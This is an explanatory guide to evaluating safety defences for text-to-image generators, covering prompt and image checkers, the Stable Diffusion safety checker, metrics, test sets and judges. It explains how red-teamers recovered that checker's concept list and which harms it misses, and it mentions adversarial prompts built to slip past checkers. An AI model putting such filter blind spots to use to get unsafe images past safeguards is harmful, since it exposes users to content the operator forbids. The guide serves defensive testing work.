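# How to compare safety defences for text-to-image generation

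## The parts of an image-generation safety pipeline and the basic measures

A text-to-image generator turns a written description, called the prompt, into a picture. Most well-known generators, including the openly released Stable Diffusion, are diffusion models. They start with random noise and remove it over tens of small steps, using the prompt to guide each step, until a picture remains. Developers train them on very large collections of images from the web, and the trained models can produce sexual, violent or hateful pictures, occasionally even when the prompt doesn't ask for them.

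Operators of image services therefore add safeguards. A prompt checker screens the user's text and can block generation. An image checker screens the finished picture and can block it from being shown to the user. Model-side safety changes the generator or its sampling to make unsafe images less likely, without a separate filter. The pipeline is the whole chain from request to displayed image, with every checker at its actual setting. The policy is the written rule that defines which images count as unsafe.

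### What each part receives

Suppose a user types "a medieval battle at dawn, oil painting" into a service whose policy allows battle scenes but forbids gore. The prompt checker runs first and has only those seven words to check. They don't determine how bloody the painting will be, because the generator starts from random noise and produces a different picture for each random seed. If the prompt passes, the generator runs, and the image checker then checks the picture itself, where it can detect blood. If the picture also passes, the service displays it.

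The image checker often receives only the image. That is enough for judging gore, but less so for applying rules that depend on the image's purpose. A photorealistic picture of a flooded polling station could illustrate a novel or a false news story, and the prompt may be the only way to tell which. Some image checkers also accept text, so an operator can include the prompt, and test reports should state whether it was included.

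The stages also differ in how much computation they use before a refusal. Refusing at the prompt stage takes almost none, while refusing at the image stage happens after the service has run the whole generation. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When Guidance Becomes a Guard*, built a detector that works during generation. It reads the generator's internal activations at steps 5, 10 and 15 of 50 and stops the run after step 15 if the risk score is too high, which cut the time spent on stopped runs by over 60%. Unlike a prompt checker, such a detector can use information about the developing image, but it must decide before the image is finished.

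### Kinds of checker

The simplest prompt checker is a word list, which blocks any prompt that contains a listed term. The check takes about a millisecond, but it ignores context. If "knife" is on the list, a prompt about a chef's knife is blocked along with one about a murderer's. The list also misses unsafe requests written in ordinary words.

Small text classifiers are the next step up. Developers fine-tune a compact language model, usually from the BERT family of the late 2010s, on prompts labelled safe or unsafe, and use it to score new prompts. In *JailbreakDiffBench*, a benchmark for attacks on and defences of image generators, Jin, Weng and colleagues timed three of these classifiers at 17 to 31 milliseconds per prompt. What a classifier catches depends on which training prompts its labellers marked unsafe. This is also true of the commercial moderation services of Microsoft, Google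 and OpenAI, but operators who use them cannot inspect the labels. Other classifiers, such as Latent Guard, work on the numerical representation of the prompt produced by the generator's own text encoder.

Language-model checkers are chat models, either general-purpose or tuned for moderation, that receive the prompt and an instruction to classify it. The operator can change what they look for by rewriting the instruction, and can add worked examples. In tests by Jin and colleagues, adding examples made GPT-4o-mini block fewer acceptable prompts but also catch fewer unsafe ones. These checkers are comparatively slow, with Llama Guard 3, Meta's open moderation model, taking about 1.4 seconds per prompt.

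A common lightweight design for image checkers uses an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents the content of a picture. The embedding usually comes from CLIP, an OpenAI model trained to give an image and its caption similar embeddings. The checker then needs only a small decision rule to classify the embedding. *UnsafeBench* (Qu, Shen and colleagues, 2024) describes several such checkers. Q16 compares the image's embedding with two learned text embeddings, one for morally positive content and one for morally negative content, and picks the nearer one. MultiHeaded applies five small classifiers to the embedding, for sexual, violent, shocking, hateful and political images, all trained on 800 labelled pictures from image generators. NudeNet, which often appears alongside them in research, doesn't use CLIP. Its developers trained an image network on roughly 160,000 automatically labelled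 pictures to recognise nudity.

Vision-language models take a picture and a written instruction and answer in words. This makes them flexible, but a checker built on one also depends on the questions asked and how the answers are sorted, so a model name such as "GPT-4V" or "LLaVA" doesn't fully identify the checker. Qu and colleagues asked each model three differently worded questions about every picture, had a smaller language model sort the answers into safe, unsafe and uncertain, and took a majority vote, counting a refusal to answer as a vote for unsafe. Their GPT-4V checker cost about $20 and took about 50 minutes per thousand images. These figures come from an older generation of models, but they explain why so many research groups still use embeddings.

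### The Stable Diffusion safety checker

One embedding-based checker deserves a closer look, because its code is public and because it still serves as a baseline in research. The developers of Stable Diffusion shipped it with the model in 2022 and documented it poorly. Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022), in *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, worked out its operation from the code:

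1. The generator finishes an image.
2. CLIP's image encoder converts the image into an embedding, *v*.
3. The checker computes the cosine similarity between *v* and each of 17 stored embeddings, *c*₁ to *c*₁₇. Cosine similarity measures how nearly two vectors point in the same direction, whatever their length. Each stored embedding is the CLIP encoding of a short text that names an unwanted concept.
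4. Each concept has its own threshold, *t*ᵢ. If any one similarity exceeds its threshold, the checker discards the image.

There is one refinement. The checker also compares the image with three "special care" concepts, and a match with any of them makes the main test stricter. Bumblebee's *safety checker*, a port of the code to another programming language, shows by how much. The whole rule is to block the image if, for some *i*,

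cos(*v*, *c*ᵢ) > *t*ᵢ − δ,

where δ is 0.01 if the image matches a special care concept and 0 otherwise. With an invented threshold of 0.20, an image with a similarity of 0.195 would normally pass. If it also matched a special care concept, the threshold would drop to 0.19 and the checker would block it.

The checker can react only to the concepts on its list, which the developers had published only as embeddings. In *Add safety module functionality to readme*, a proposed addition to the model's documentation, natolambert writes that this was done to make the filter harder to reverse-engineer. Rando and colleagues recovered the list by encoding candidate words and looking for matches. They found 15 of the 17 concepts exactly and the other two very nearly. All 17 concern sexual content or nudity, and the three special care concepts stand for depictions of children. The checker has no concepts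 for violence, gore or hate.

*Beyond the Safety Tax* (Meng, Dong and colleagues, 2025) measured this gap by running Stable Diffusion 1.4 with and without the checker on I2P, a widely used set of prompts that tend to produce inappropriate images. The checker reduced the share of unsafe images from 23% to 8% in the sexual category, but only from 32% to 28% in the violence category. An automatic combination of Q16 and NudeNet judged the images, so the exact values deserve some caution, but the contrast is what the checker's concept list would lead one to expect. Testers would come to opposite views of the same checker depending on whether their policy covers only nudity or violence as well.

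Checking images by embedding similarity also produces odd false alarms. When Rando and colleagues asked for a photograph of Donald Trump jumping into a pool in a swimsuit, the checker blocked 8 of 15 harmless results. It blocked none when they replaced Trump with Joe Biden, Penélope Cruz, "a man" or "a woman".

A tester also cannot assume that the checker is present, because a model's name does not show which defences ran. According to a forum answer in *SDXL Safety Checker*, Hugging Face's standard pipeline for the later Stable Diffusion XL does not include the checker, although a developer can add it manually.

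### Model-side safety

Guidance during sampling changes how the generator turns noise into a picture without changing its weights. Diffusion models already use a form of guidance to follow the prompt. At each step, the network makes one prediction with the prompt and one without it, and the sampler exaggerates the difference. *Safe Latent Diffusion* (Schramowski, 2023) adds a third prediction, for a text that names unsafe subjects, and steers the picture away from them. The operator can set the strength of the steering, and Schramowski tested four strengths.

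Concept removal by fine-tuning changes the model's weights. In ESD, a widely used example, developers train the model further until it no longer produces a chosen concept, such as nudity, when prompted for it. The safeguard is then part of the model and has no setting that can be adjusted at the time of a request. Developers can also intervene before training. Stability AI's *Stable Safety* describes filters that remove unsafe images from the training data of the Stable Diffusion versions the company develops alone.

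Both kinds of intervention have limits. Guidance depends on what the model has already learned about the unsafe concept, as Meng and colleagues point out, and fine-tuning can make a model forget things that it should keep. In their I2P runs the two methods did equally well on sexual images, where each lowered the unsafe share from 23% to 10%, and very differently on violent ones, where guidance brought it from 32% to 14% and ESD only to 26%. (They were testing a rival method of their own, so these are not neutral figures.)

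Model-side safety never refuses a prompt. The user always gets an image, though it may be tamer or slightly damaged. Because there are no blocks to count, a tester can measure the effect only by running the same prompts through the generator with and without the safeguard and judging both sets of images.

### The pipeline in symbols

Jin and colleagues write a pipeline as a triplet, *S* = (*C*ₚ, *D*, *C*ᵢ). Here *C*ₚ is the prompt checker, *D* the generator and *C*ᵢ the image checker. Each checker returns 1 to let an item through and 0 to block it. For a prompt *p*, the pipeline as a whole returns

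*C*(*p*) = 1 if *C*ₚ(*p*) = 1 and *C*ᵢ(*D*(*p*)) = 1, and *C*(*p*) = 0 otherwise.

So a user receives an image only if both checkers agree. Model-side safety enters as a different generator, *D*′ in place of *D*.

The judge is the person or model that decides whether an image breaks the policy. It is used only for the test and is not part of the triplet. It returns 1 for a harmful image, whereas the checkers return 1 for content they pass, so results are easy to misread. The judge has to be separate from the image checker because, if the checker's own decisions were used to score it, every image it passed would count as safe and its score would be perfect. An unsafe image reaches the user when *C*(*p*) = 1 and Judge(*D*(*p*)) = 1.

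The expression *D*(*p*) could be read as implying that each prompt has one image, but the image also depends on the random seed, so the judge must examine the same image that the image checker examined. Jin and colleagues define an ideal pipeline as one that returns 0 for every prompt that requests prohibited content. By that definition, the pipeline fails if a prohibited request produces a harmless image, even though the user sees nothing harmful. A tester can sort test items by request or by image, but has to use the same method throughout.

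### Three measures and the threshold on one table

The figures below are invented. A tester sends 100 requests through a pipeline with both checkers set to log their decisions without blocking anything, so the generator runs every time and the judge can rate all 100 images. The judge finds 20 unsafe and 80 acceptable.

| Prompt checker | Image checker | Unsafe images | Acceptable images | Result in live service |
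|---|---|---|---|---|
| blocks | blocks | 9 | 1 | refusal |
| blocks | passes | 3 | 3 | refusal |
| passes | blocks | 3 | 2 | refusal |
| passes | passes | 5 | 74 | image shown |
| **Total** | | **20** | **80** | |

The detection rate is the share of unsafe items that a checker or pipeline blocks. Researchers also call it recall or the true positive rate. The prompt checker blocks 9 + 3 = 12 of the 20 unsafe items, or 60%. The image checker on its own also blocks 12. The pipeline blocks 15, or 75%.

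The false block rate, or false positive rate, is the share of acceptable requests or images that a checker or pipeline blocks. It is 4 in 80 (5%) for the prompt checker, 3 in 80 (3.75%) for the image checker and 6 in 80 (7.5%) for the pipeline.

The unsafe-shown rate is the share of all test requests that end with an unsafe image being shown to the user, which is 5% in this example. Unlike the other two measures, it depends on the mix of requests. If only 2 requests in 100 led to unsafe images and the pipeline still detected 75% of them, the unsafe-shown rate would be 0.5%. A low rate may therefore reflect test prompts that rarely lead to unsafe images as much as good defences.

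Most checkers produce a score and block anything that scores above a threshold. Suppose the operator lowers the image checker's threshold, so that it catches 2 of the 5 unsafe images that previously got through but also blocks 6 more acceptable ones. The pipeline's detection rate rises to 85% and its false block rate doubles to 15%. Hugging Face's *safety checker* has a setting that shifts all its thresholds at once, with a note beside it that a stronger filter is more likely to block benign images.

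Choosing the threshold is a separate matter from how well the score distinguishes safe requests from unsafe ones. Li and colleagues set their threshold using 200 safe prompts kept out of training. Their detector flags a request only if at most 14 of those prompts score as high or higher. This method ties the threshold to a tolerable level of false blocks and requires no examples of attacks.

The table also shows why pipelines are hard to compare. Tested separately, each checker misses 40% of unsafe images. If the misses were independent, both checkers would miss 16% and the pipeline would detect 84%. It detects 75%, because the checkers tend to fail on the same requests. Real checkers do this too. Qu and colleagues found 58 hateful images that both Q16 and GPT-4V passed as safe, although the two work quite differently. The overlap in misses can also be small, as with Q16 and NudeNet, which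 researchers pair because Q16 does not cover sexual content and NudeNet covers little else. Each part also changes what the next one receives. In live service, the prompt checker would remove 12 of the 20 unsafe cases, and the image checker would catch 3 of the remaining 8, or 37.5%, rather than the 60% it caught alone. Model-side safety also shifts the images that the checker receives, perhaps towards milder cases that are harder to detect. These effects can't be predicted from the parts' separate scores, which is why Jin and colleagues call for testing checkers and generators in combination.

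## Setting the policy and building the test sets

A test of safety defences starts from the written policy, because the policy defines what counts as a miss. If a tester adds pictures of trademarked cartoon characters to the test images, a nudity checker will let nearly all of them through. The test is fair only if the policy forbids those pictures and the tester reports that the checker's developers did not design it to catch them.

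### From policy to categories

Researchers divide unsafe content in different ways. Qu and colleagues used the eleven categories of a content policy OpenAI wrote for DALL·E, which include hate, violence, sexual content, political images and spam. Jin and colleagues used nine, including copyright, which is not on the DALL·E list. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *T2I-RiskyPrompt*, compared the usage policies of seven image platforms and technology companies and settled on six broad categories with fourteen subcategories.

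The subcategories can matter more than the headings. T2I-RiskyPrompt divides violence into "weapons and conflicts" and "bloody content", and treats both as risky. The policy in the earlier example allows battle scenes, such as a painting of a medieval battle, but forbids gore. A tester who adopted all of T2I-RiskyPrompt's violence prompts would therefore penalise a checker for following that policy. To avoid this, each category needs a written definition, with examples of what is allowed and what is forbidden. The tester should also record the policy's date, since companies revise their policies, as OpenAI did for DALL·E in January 2024.

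Some rules are hard to test with pictures. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), who are not the T2I-RiskyPrompt team, started with ten policy categories for TwoHamsters, the prompt set in *When Safe Concepts Become Unsafe*. Reviewers couldn't agree whether pictures that defamed a religion belonged under hate, harassment or humiliation, so the team merged overlapping categories. It also dropped risks that were too abstract to show reliably in an image, leaving six categories.

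### Mapping each checker to the policy

The tester then works out which of the policy's categories each checker covers. Qu and colleagues did this by reading each checker's documentation and examining its training data. Q16, for example, detects "morally negative" pictures, which is not a policy category. The definition behind its training data includes concepts such as harm, inequality and degradation, which Qu and colleagues matched to nine of their eleven categories, all except sexual content and spam. They matched NudeNet and the Stable Diffusion safety checker only to sexual content.

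Documentation is often too thin to show which categories a defence covers. CompVis' *Model Card for stable-diffusion-safety-checker* describes the checker as a tool for identifying "NSFW" (not safe for work) images and leaves many other fields blank. A reader could easily take "NSFW" to include gore. The concept list that Rando and colleagues recovered from the code is much better evidence, and it contains only sexual concepts. For vision-language models, Qu and colleagues assumed coverage of all eleven categories, which is a guess about what the models learned. They credited GPT-4V with full coverage because the categories came from OpenAI's own policy, and LLaVA and InstructBLIP because their developers had trained them on data that GPT-4V generated. Writing the policy's definitions into the instruction, as Qu and colleagues did in two of their three prompts, at least specifies what the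 model should look for.

With the mapping done, the tester can report two detection rates. If category *c* contains *n*꜀ unsafe items and the checker blocks a share *r*꜀ of them, its detection rate over a set of categories *S* is

detection(*S*) = Σ *n*꜀*r*꜀ / Σ *n*꜀, with both sums taken over the categories in *S*.

For the shared-category score, *S* contains the categories that the policy and the checker share. For the full-policy score, *S* contains every category in the policy. The shared-category score measures how well the checker handles the policy categories it was built to detect, while the full-policy score measures how well it covers everything the operator needs to catch.

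The per-category results of Jin and colleagues show how large the gap can be. Suppose a tester maps OpenAI's Omni-Moderation to only three of their nine categories: hate, physical harm and sexual content. Weighting its published rates by the number of prompts in each category gives a shared score of 58% on those three categories and a full-policy score of 30% on all nine. On copyright alone, it caught 5%. The same calculations give GPT-4o-mini 88% and 79%. The choice of categories therefore changes Omni-Moderation's score by 28 percentage points and GPT-4o-mini's by 9. These figures don't rank the two checkers, because GPT-4o-mini also blocked far more acceptable prompts.

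Scoring against the policy is easier when a checker reports each category separately. According to OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026), the model returns a flag and a score for each category as well as an overall flag, so a tester can ignore categories outside the policy. If a checker returns only "safe" or "unsafe", the tester can't do this, and has to count and explain a false block whenever it blocks a picture for a reason outside the policy.

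Two checkers can be compared directly only on categories that both cover. The four categories that Q16 and MultiHeaded share are hate, violence, shocking content and political images. Q16 and NudeNet share none, so they can't be ranked on a common score.

### Four sets of requests

A full test needs four kinds of request, because each kind reveals a different failure. The examples below assume the policy that allows battles and forbids gore.

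| Set | Example | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | a lighthouse in fog, watercolour | false block rate in everyday use |
| Borderline benign | a medieval battle at dawn, oil painting | false block rate near the line |
| Plainly harmful | a close-up of mutilated soldiers | detection rate |
| Adversarial | the same close-up, reworded to slip past the checkers | bypass rate and attack success rate |

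The best source of ordinary requests is a random sample of the service's own logs. Researchers without access to logs often use DiffusionDB, a large collection of prompts from real users. Jin and colleagues took 10,000 benign prompts from it. For their image tests, they chose 1,000 benign prompts using a harmfulness score included in the collection. They probably took the lowest-scoring prompts, in which case the set contains few borderline cases and a checker will block a smaller share of it than of real traffic.

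Borderline benign requests fill that gap. The tester usually has to write them from the policy, by choosing the nearest permitted subject to each forbidden one. TwoHamsters is a useful model. It includes prompts that pair a syringe with white powder, which together suggest drug use, and prompts for the syringe alone and the powder alone. A checker that blocks all three has probably learned to react to each object on its own rather than to the combination.

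The plainly harmful set should have enough prompts in every category to score each one separately. Jin and colleagues' set ranges from 213 prompts for abuse to 594 for shocking content. At a measured detection rate of 50%, the margin of error is about 7 percentage points with 213 prompts and about 14 with 50, the number per category they used in their later attack tests. A 14-point margin is too wide to tell most checkers apart.

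The adversarial set contains 2,000 prompts, all from one attack method, MMA-Diffusion. Half are the original attack prompts, which contain strings that aren't dictionary words, and the other half are the same prompts with those strings removed. A good result on this set is evidence about one attack, and other attacks may work very differently.

The four sets need separate scores. Omni-Moderation caught about 30% of the plainly harmful prompts and 70% of the adversarial ones. Its published overall detection rate is 44%, which matches the per-category results only if the harmful and adversarial prompts are pooled. If Jin and colleagues had collected twice as many adversarial prompts, the same checker would have scored about 51%.

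### When the prompt and the image deserve different labels

A prompt's label describes the request, and the generated picture may not match it. This matters for I2P, the prompt set used in many of the published comparisons. It contains 4,703 prompts, which its creators sorted into categories such as violence, sexual content and harassment. Jin and colleagues had human annotators relabel every prompt. The annotators judged 36.3% to be safe or irrelevant to image safety and assigned another 35.1% to copyright, a category missing from the original labels. The share labelled sexual fell from 17.7% to 2.6% (122 prompts).

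Under a policy with no copyright rule, a prompt checker that agreed perfectly with the new annotators would block only the 28.6% of I2P outside those two large groups. A tester who counted every I2P prompt as harmful would then report that the checker misses more than 70% of unsafe requests.

I2P is still useful after the relabelling, because a prompt with harmless wording can produce an unsafe picture. The prompt labels don't show which prompts will do this, so the right test is to generate images and look at them. T2I-RiskyPrompt measured the share of risky images produced by several prompt sets. I2P had the lowest share, at 32%, while the other earlier sets ranged from 46% to 55%.

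The solution is to label the request and each image separately. Evaluators should then score an image checker only against the image labels. If a request for gore produces a harmless landscape, the checker is right to pass it. A prompt checker that blocks the same request is right only if the policy forbids requesting gore as well as showing it.

#### Harmless concepts that combine badly

Two concepts that are acceptable separately can be unsafe together, such as a child and a gambling arcade. Zhang and colleagues built TwoHamsters to study such pairs. They asked a language model to suggest pairs while playing people of different ages, faiths and occupations, and experts kept 51 of them. Another model wrote about 100,000 candidate prompts. After automatic filtering and checks by three experts, the main set had 5,851 prompts for pairs and 11,702 for single concepts.

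The team then ran the pair prompts through ten text-to-image models. An automatic evaluator recorded whether both concepts appeared in each picture and whether the picture was unsafe. A model "defended" against a prompt unless both were true. These are the results for four of the models:

| Generator | Both concepts appear | Defended, all prompts | Defended, when both appear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 49% | 59% | 15% |
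| Stable Diffusion XL | 77% | 28% | 7% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 93% | 9% | 3% |
| FLUX.1 | 99% | 2% | 1% |

Stable Diffusion 1.4 looks safest in the middle column, but mostly because it is bad at following prompts. It failed to draw both concepts for 51% of the prompts, and all of those failures count as successful defences. It drew both concepts without the unsafe meaning for only 7%. A tester who compares generators has to separate these two cases, or the generator that is worse at following prompts will rank as safer.

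The FLUX.1 figures need more caution because Zhang and colleagues used FLUX.1 to screen their candidate prompts. They discarded about 60,000 prompts whose FLUX.1 pictures didn't match the intended concepts closely enough. The experts then looked at the same pictures and removed prompts whose images didn't have the intended safety status. This screening almost guaranteed that FLUX.1 would fail on nearly all the surviving prompts. The evidence for the broader trend is stronger, since Stable Diffusion 3.5 and CogView4 weren't used in the screening and still defended against fewer than 10% of the prompts.

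Of the FLUX.1 images, the existing Stable Diffusion safety checker caught none, Q16 caught 53%, and a text classifier that reads only the prompt caught 83%. The Stable Diffusion checker failed largely because it screens for sexual content, and only 5 of the 51 pairs fall into that category. Even in those pairs, the unsafe meaning may be an innuendo, as in the example of milk with a banana. Many operators would allow that picture, so it shouldn't be in their unsafe set.

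The text classifier's 83% detection rate also looks worse when its false blocks are counted. The precision, accuracy and detection figures that Zhang and colleagues published together imply that it blocked about 35% of the safe items. The test had more than ten unsafe items for every safe one, so even a checker that blocked everything would have a precision (the share of blocked items that are really unsafe) of over 90%. Zhang and colleagues warn that this mix can inflate precision, and they concentrate on detection. Combining the classifier with Q16 raised detection to 92%, with about the same share of false blocks.

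### Prompts chosen because they work

T2I-RiskyPrompt does more than most test sets to ensure that its prompts produce the intended images. Zhang and colleagues collected 12,251 prompts. Those for pornography, violence and disturbing content came from earlier datasets, including I2P. For copyright, they found pictures on the web and had GPT-4o describe them. For illegal activity, they randomly combined visual elements suggested by GPT-4o.

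A version of GPT-4o tuned for the task then rewrote every prompt in clear English, and the team removed near-duplicates. GPT-4o proposed a category for each remaining prompt, and people checked it. The team then generated images with Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX and dropped prompts whose images didn't show the intended risky content. That left 6,432 prompts, each with a written reason for its risk, and 20,792 risky images.

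This selection gives a tester plenty of unsafe images, which is what a test of image checkers needs. In the team's own comparison, 74% of the images from T2I-RiskyPrompt were risky. But the selection biases other uses of the set:

- It overstates how often harmful requests succeed, because the team removed the ones that failed.
- It puts Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX at a disadvantage against other generators. Stable Diffusion 3 had the highest average risk of the eight models that the team tested, which may partly reflect its role in choosing the prompts.
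- It leaves out prompts that are dangerous only on some other generator.
- The rewriting makes the harmful intent clearer than many users would, which probably makes a prompt checker's work easier.

The team's scoring adds to the first of these, because they generated two images per prompt and counted the prompt as successful if either was risky. If each image had an independent 50% chance of being risky, 75% of prompts would count as successes. This kind of risk ratio is therefore not comparable with a share of unsafe images. To compare generators more fairly, a tester can write prompts from the policy and either keep them all, whatever they produce, or screen them on a generator outside the comparison.

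### Collecting images directly

A test of an image checker can also use existing pictures. For UnsafeBench, Qu and colleagues drew 158 search terms from the DALL·E category definitions and a language model's examples. They used the terms to search LAION-5B, a huge index of web images, and Lexica, a public gallery of AI-generated ones, and collected 12,932 pictures after removing duplicates.

Three of the researchers labelled the pictures. Two independently marked each one safe, unsafe or, if it was too blurry or otherwise impossible to judge, not applicable. When they disagreed, the third also labelled the picture and the majority decided. In another round, they assigned each unsafe picture to its main category. They dropped the 2,786 pictures marked not applicable, leaving 6,098 safe and 4,048 unsafe ones.

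Agreement between the annotators was only moderate, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.47. This statistic compares the observed agreement, *P*, with the agreement expected by chance, *P*ₑ:

κ = (*P* − *P*ₑ) / (1 − *P*ₑ).

Kappa is 1 when annotators always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than chance. If the annotators used each label about as often as it appears in the final labels, chance agreement was about 37%, and a kappa of 0.47 means they gave the same label to about two pictures in three, even though they had studied the definitions and worked together. Part of any checker's apparent error on UnsafeBench is therefore disagreement about the policy itself, and small differences between checkers mean little.

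The safe pictures in UnsafeBench came from searches for unsafe terms, so they resemble borderline benign items more than everyday ones. A false block rate measured on them will probably be higher than the rate an operator would see in ordinary traffic.

### Overlap with training data

A checker may have been trained on some of the test items. NSFW_Detector, one of the checkers in UnsafeBench, was trained on a subset of LAION-400M. The benchmark's real-world images come from LAION-5B, a later collection from the same organisation, so some of them could have been in NSFW_Detector's training data. Qu and colleagues don't report checking for this.

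Overlap between training and test data can be a problem even without exact copies. Zhang and colleagues measured this by training two image checkers on two different splits of TwoHamsters. The random split put half of the samples in training and half in the test, so the same concept pair could appear in both, in different prompts. The stricter split tested each checker only on pairs it had never seen.

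| Checker | Detection before training | Random split | Unseen pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiHeaded | 21% | 91% | 68% |
| PerspectiveVision | 25% | 85% | 70% |

Training helped under both splits, but the random split made the gain look 15 to 22 points larger than it was for new combinations. A deployed checker will face new combinations, so testers should report the gain on those. A tester who trains or tunes a checker should keep whole subjects, sources or attack methods out of the training data rather than dividing similar prompts at random.

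Public test sets also overlap. Both T2I-RiskyPrompt and the set that Jin and colleagues built include prompts from I2P, so good results on all three partly count the same prompts more than once. Outsiders can't inspect the training data of commercial checkers, so the best protection against testing a checker on prompts it was trained on is a private set that the tester wrote after the checker's release and has never published.

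### Material that testers may not hold

Testers can't simply collect examples for every category, because possessing child sexual abuse material (CSAM) is a crime in most of the world (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026, *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*). Testing an image generator for CSAM is also difficult because a successful attempt to get past its defences would create the material. The generator developer Runway therefore limits its testing before release, which its *Our Approach to Child Safety* describes as thorough "to the extent legally permissible". The ethics board that reviewed UnsafeBench raised no objection on the condition that annotators saw no images that are illegal to view or own.

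Most operators therefore depend on evidence from organisations with the authority and procedures to handle such material. That evidence has been scarce. Rodriguez and colleagues say the field relies on very few classifiers, all opaque, to find previously unknown images. In November, OpenAI (2026) published a model card for its CSAM image classifier, covering data handling, duplicate removal, evaluations, and tests by outside partners. It developed the classifier with help from the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which runs the main US reporting line.

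The headline results use different measures, so readers need to check what each one shows. Kumari's *OpenAI steps up child safety with new image classifier and ChatGPT warnings* reports OpenAI's finding that the classifier would flag 48% fewer images than its existing system while finding about as many abusive ones. Flagged images were also about twice as likely to show abuse, as expected when 52% as many flags yield about the same number of finds. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) adds results from early partners. Reviewers at fal confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags as previously unknown CSAM, which is a precision and doesn't show how many images the classifier missed. SafetyKit found that the classifier detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations, which is a detection rate for one kind of image. OpenAI's own comparison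 used pictures that users had uploaded, so it is weaker evidence about the output of an image generator.

Operators can check some parts of their defences without holding the images. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind* lists sources of hashes, short digital fingerprints of known CSAM, including a list from NCMEC for AI-generated material. A service can compare each picture's hash with such a list, but a newly generated picture usually won't be on it, so a classifier has to handle the new ones. Some vendors design their classifiers to avoid storing anything illegal. Hive's *CSAM Detection* documentation describes a service that converts each picture into an embedding, permanently deletes the original and classifies the embedding. Organisations that want OpenAI's classifier must have a way to review flagged content and report it to NCMEC, according to ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children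 with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026).

An operator can also test the prompt checker alone, after taking legal advice on the wording of the prompts and disconnecting the generator so that it cannot produce an image. The image stage then remains untested for this category, and the results table should mark that cell "not tested". The full-policy score should exclude the category, with a note stating the exclusion. Readers could mistake a blank cell for a zero or a pass, which would mislead them about the most serious content in the policy.

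## Deciding which generated images are unsafe

After running the test requests through a pipeline, the tester must determine which of the images that reached the user are unsafe. A test can produce thousands of images, so testers usually use a model to classify them, and its mistakes directly affect the unsafe-shown rate.

### Keeping the judge independent

In T2I-RiskyPrompt, Zhang and colleagues added Q16 as an image checker to Stable Diffusion 1.4 and scored the images it let through with a separate vision-language model. The share of prompts that led to a risky image fell from 79% to 51%. If they had also used Q16 as the judge, at the same threshold, the share would have been 0%, no matter how many unsafe images Q16 had missed.

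A judge can make the same mistakes as the checker even if it is a different program. Q16, MultiHeaded and the Stable Diffusion safety checker all classify CLIP embeddings, so a detail that CLIP represents poorly is hard for all three to detect. Two models trained on the same labelled images can also learn the same labelling errors.

Suppose a generator makes 100 unsafe images, the checker blocks 60 of them, and the judge would detect 90 of the full 100. If the judge's ten misses are spread evenly, it detects 36 of the 40 images that get through. If the checker also missed all ten, the judge detects only 30. A rival pipeline whose checker's misses are unrelated to the judge's could also let through 40 unsafe images but have 36 detected. It would look less safe even though both let through the same number.

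Tuning a defence against a detector can make that detector's scores misleading. Suppose developers fine-tune a generator until NudeNet stops finding nudity in its pictures, then report NudeNet's count as the result. The training rewards any change that lowers the count, including a shift to nudity in styles or poses that NudeNet doesn't recognise. Even without training, a developer who tries twenty guidance strengths and keeps the one with the best score has partly selected for the detector's errors. Developers should tune with one detector and score the final results with another that they didn't use during development.

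The judge may also come from the same company as the generator. *OVERT* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of wrongly refused prompts, used a majority vote of GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Pixtral-12B to decide whether images were harmful. The generators it tested included DALL-E 3, which OpenAI makes along with GPT-4o, and Imagen 3, which Google makes along with Gemini. Each company may have applied similar ideas of acceptable content to its judge and its generator.

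Voting limits the influence of any one judge. If three judges each detect 90% of unsafe images and wrongly flag 3% of safe ones, and their errors are independent, a majority vote detects 97% and wrongly flags 0.3%. If the judges all make the same mistakes, voting is no more accurate than using one of them. This also applies to larger votes, such as OpenAI's grader that combines ten judgements.

### What the available judges detect

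Zhang and colleagues compared several judges on images that people had confirmed as risky. These are the shares that four of them detected:

| Judge | Explicit pornography | Bloody content | Illegal trade | Logos | Average of 14 subcategories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION's NSFW detector | 98% | 2% | 23% | 0% | 17% |
| Q16 | 11% | 89% | 21% | 0% | 48% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B with category definitions | 97% | 92% | 2% | 64% | 71% |
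| Qwen2.5-VL 3B with annotated reasons | 95% | 92% | 86% | 95% | 92% |

LAION's nudity classifier, which is built on CLIP embeddings, works reasonably well for a policy that forbids only pornography but is useless for gore. Q16 is reasonably good at detecting gore but poor at detecting pornography. Qwen2.5-VL, a small vision-language model, can apply any written policy, but it detected almost no illegal trade when given a general definition that didn't describe what illegal trade looks like.

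Testers measure the other judges against human panels, though people also disagree with each other; the kappa in UnsafeBench was 0.47. Human panels are also slow, and the work can be distressing. Zhang and colleagues gave annotators a ten-minute break after every half hour and let them withdraw at any time. They recruited people from several countries and cultures because ideas of what is offensive vary.

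#### Detection from annotated reasons

The last row of the table is reason-driven detection, the method Zhang and colleagues propose. It uses the written reasons that come with the prompts, which describe the visible elements that make the pictures risky. For a robbery prompt, the reason might be a masked person holding a weapon in a shop. The judge receives a new picture with this description and answers only whether the two match.

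The specific question helped most where the definition was vague, but it slightly lowered detection of explicit pornography. A larger model wasn't always better. With the same kind of instruction, the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL detected 77%, while the 3-billion version detected 92%.

The 92% is a detection rate, so it doesn't measure false alarms. A judge that answered "yes" to every picture would score 100%. The method also checks only for the expected harm. If a robbery prompt produces an unrelated sexual image, a judge checking for masks and weapons should answer "no".

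The reasons also reflect T2I-RiskyPrompt's own policy, which counts weapons and even medical pictures of blood as risky. A tester who uses the method therefore has to rewrite the reasons to fit the operator's policy.

#### A judge trained for the task

In *T2ISafety*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2025), a different team from the one that built the detector that works during generation, trained a judge called ImageGuard. They started from InternLM-XComposer2, a general vision-language model, and used a collection of 68,000 real and generated images. As with UnsafeBench, two people labelled each image, and a third joined when they disagreed. The labels included a category for each unsafe image.

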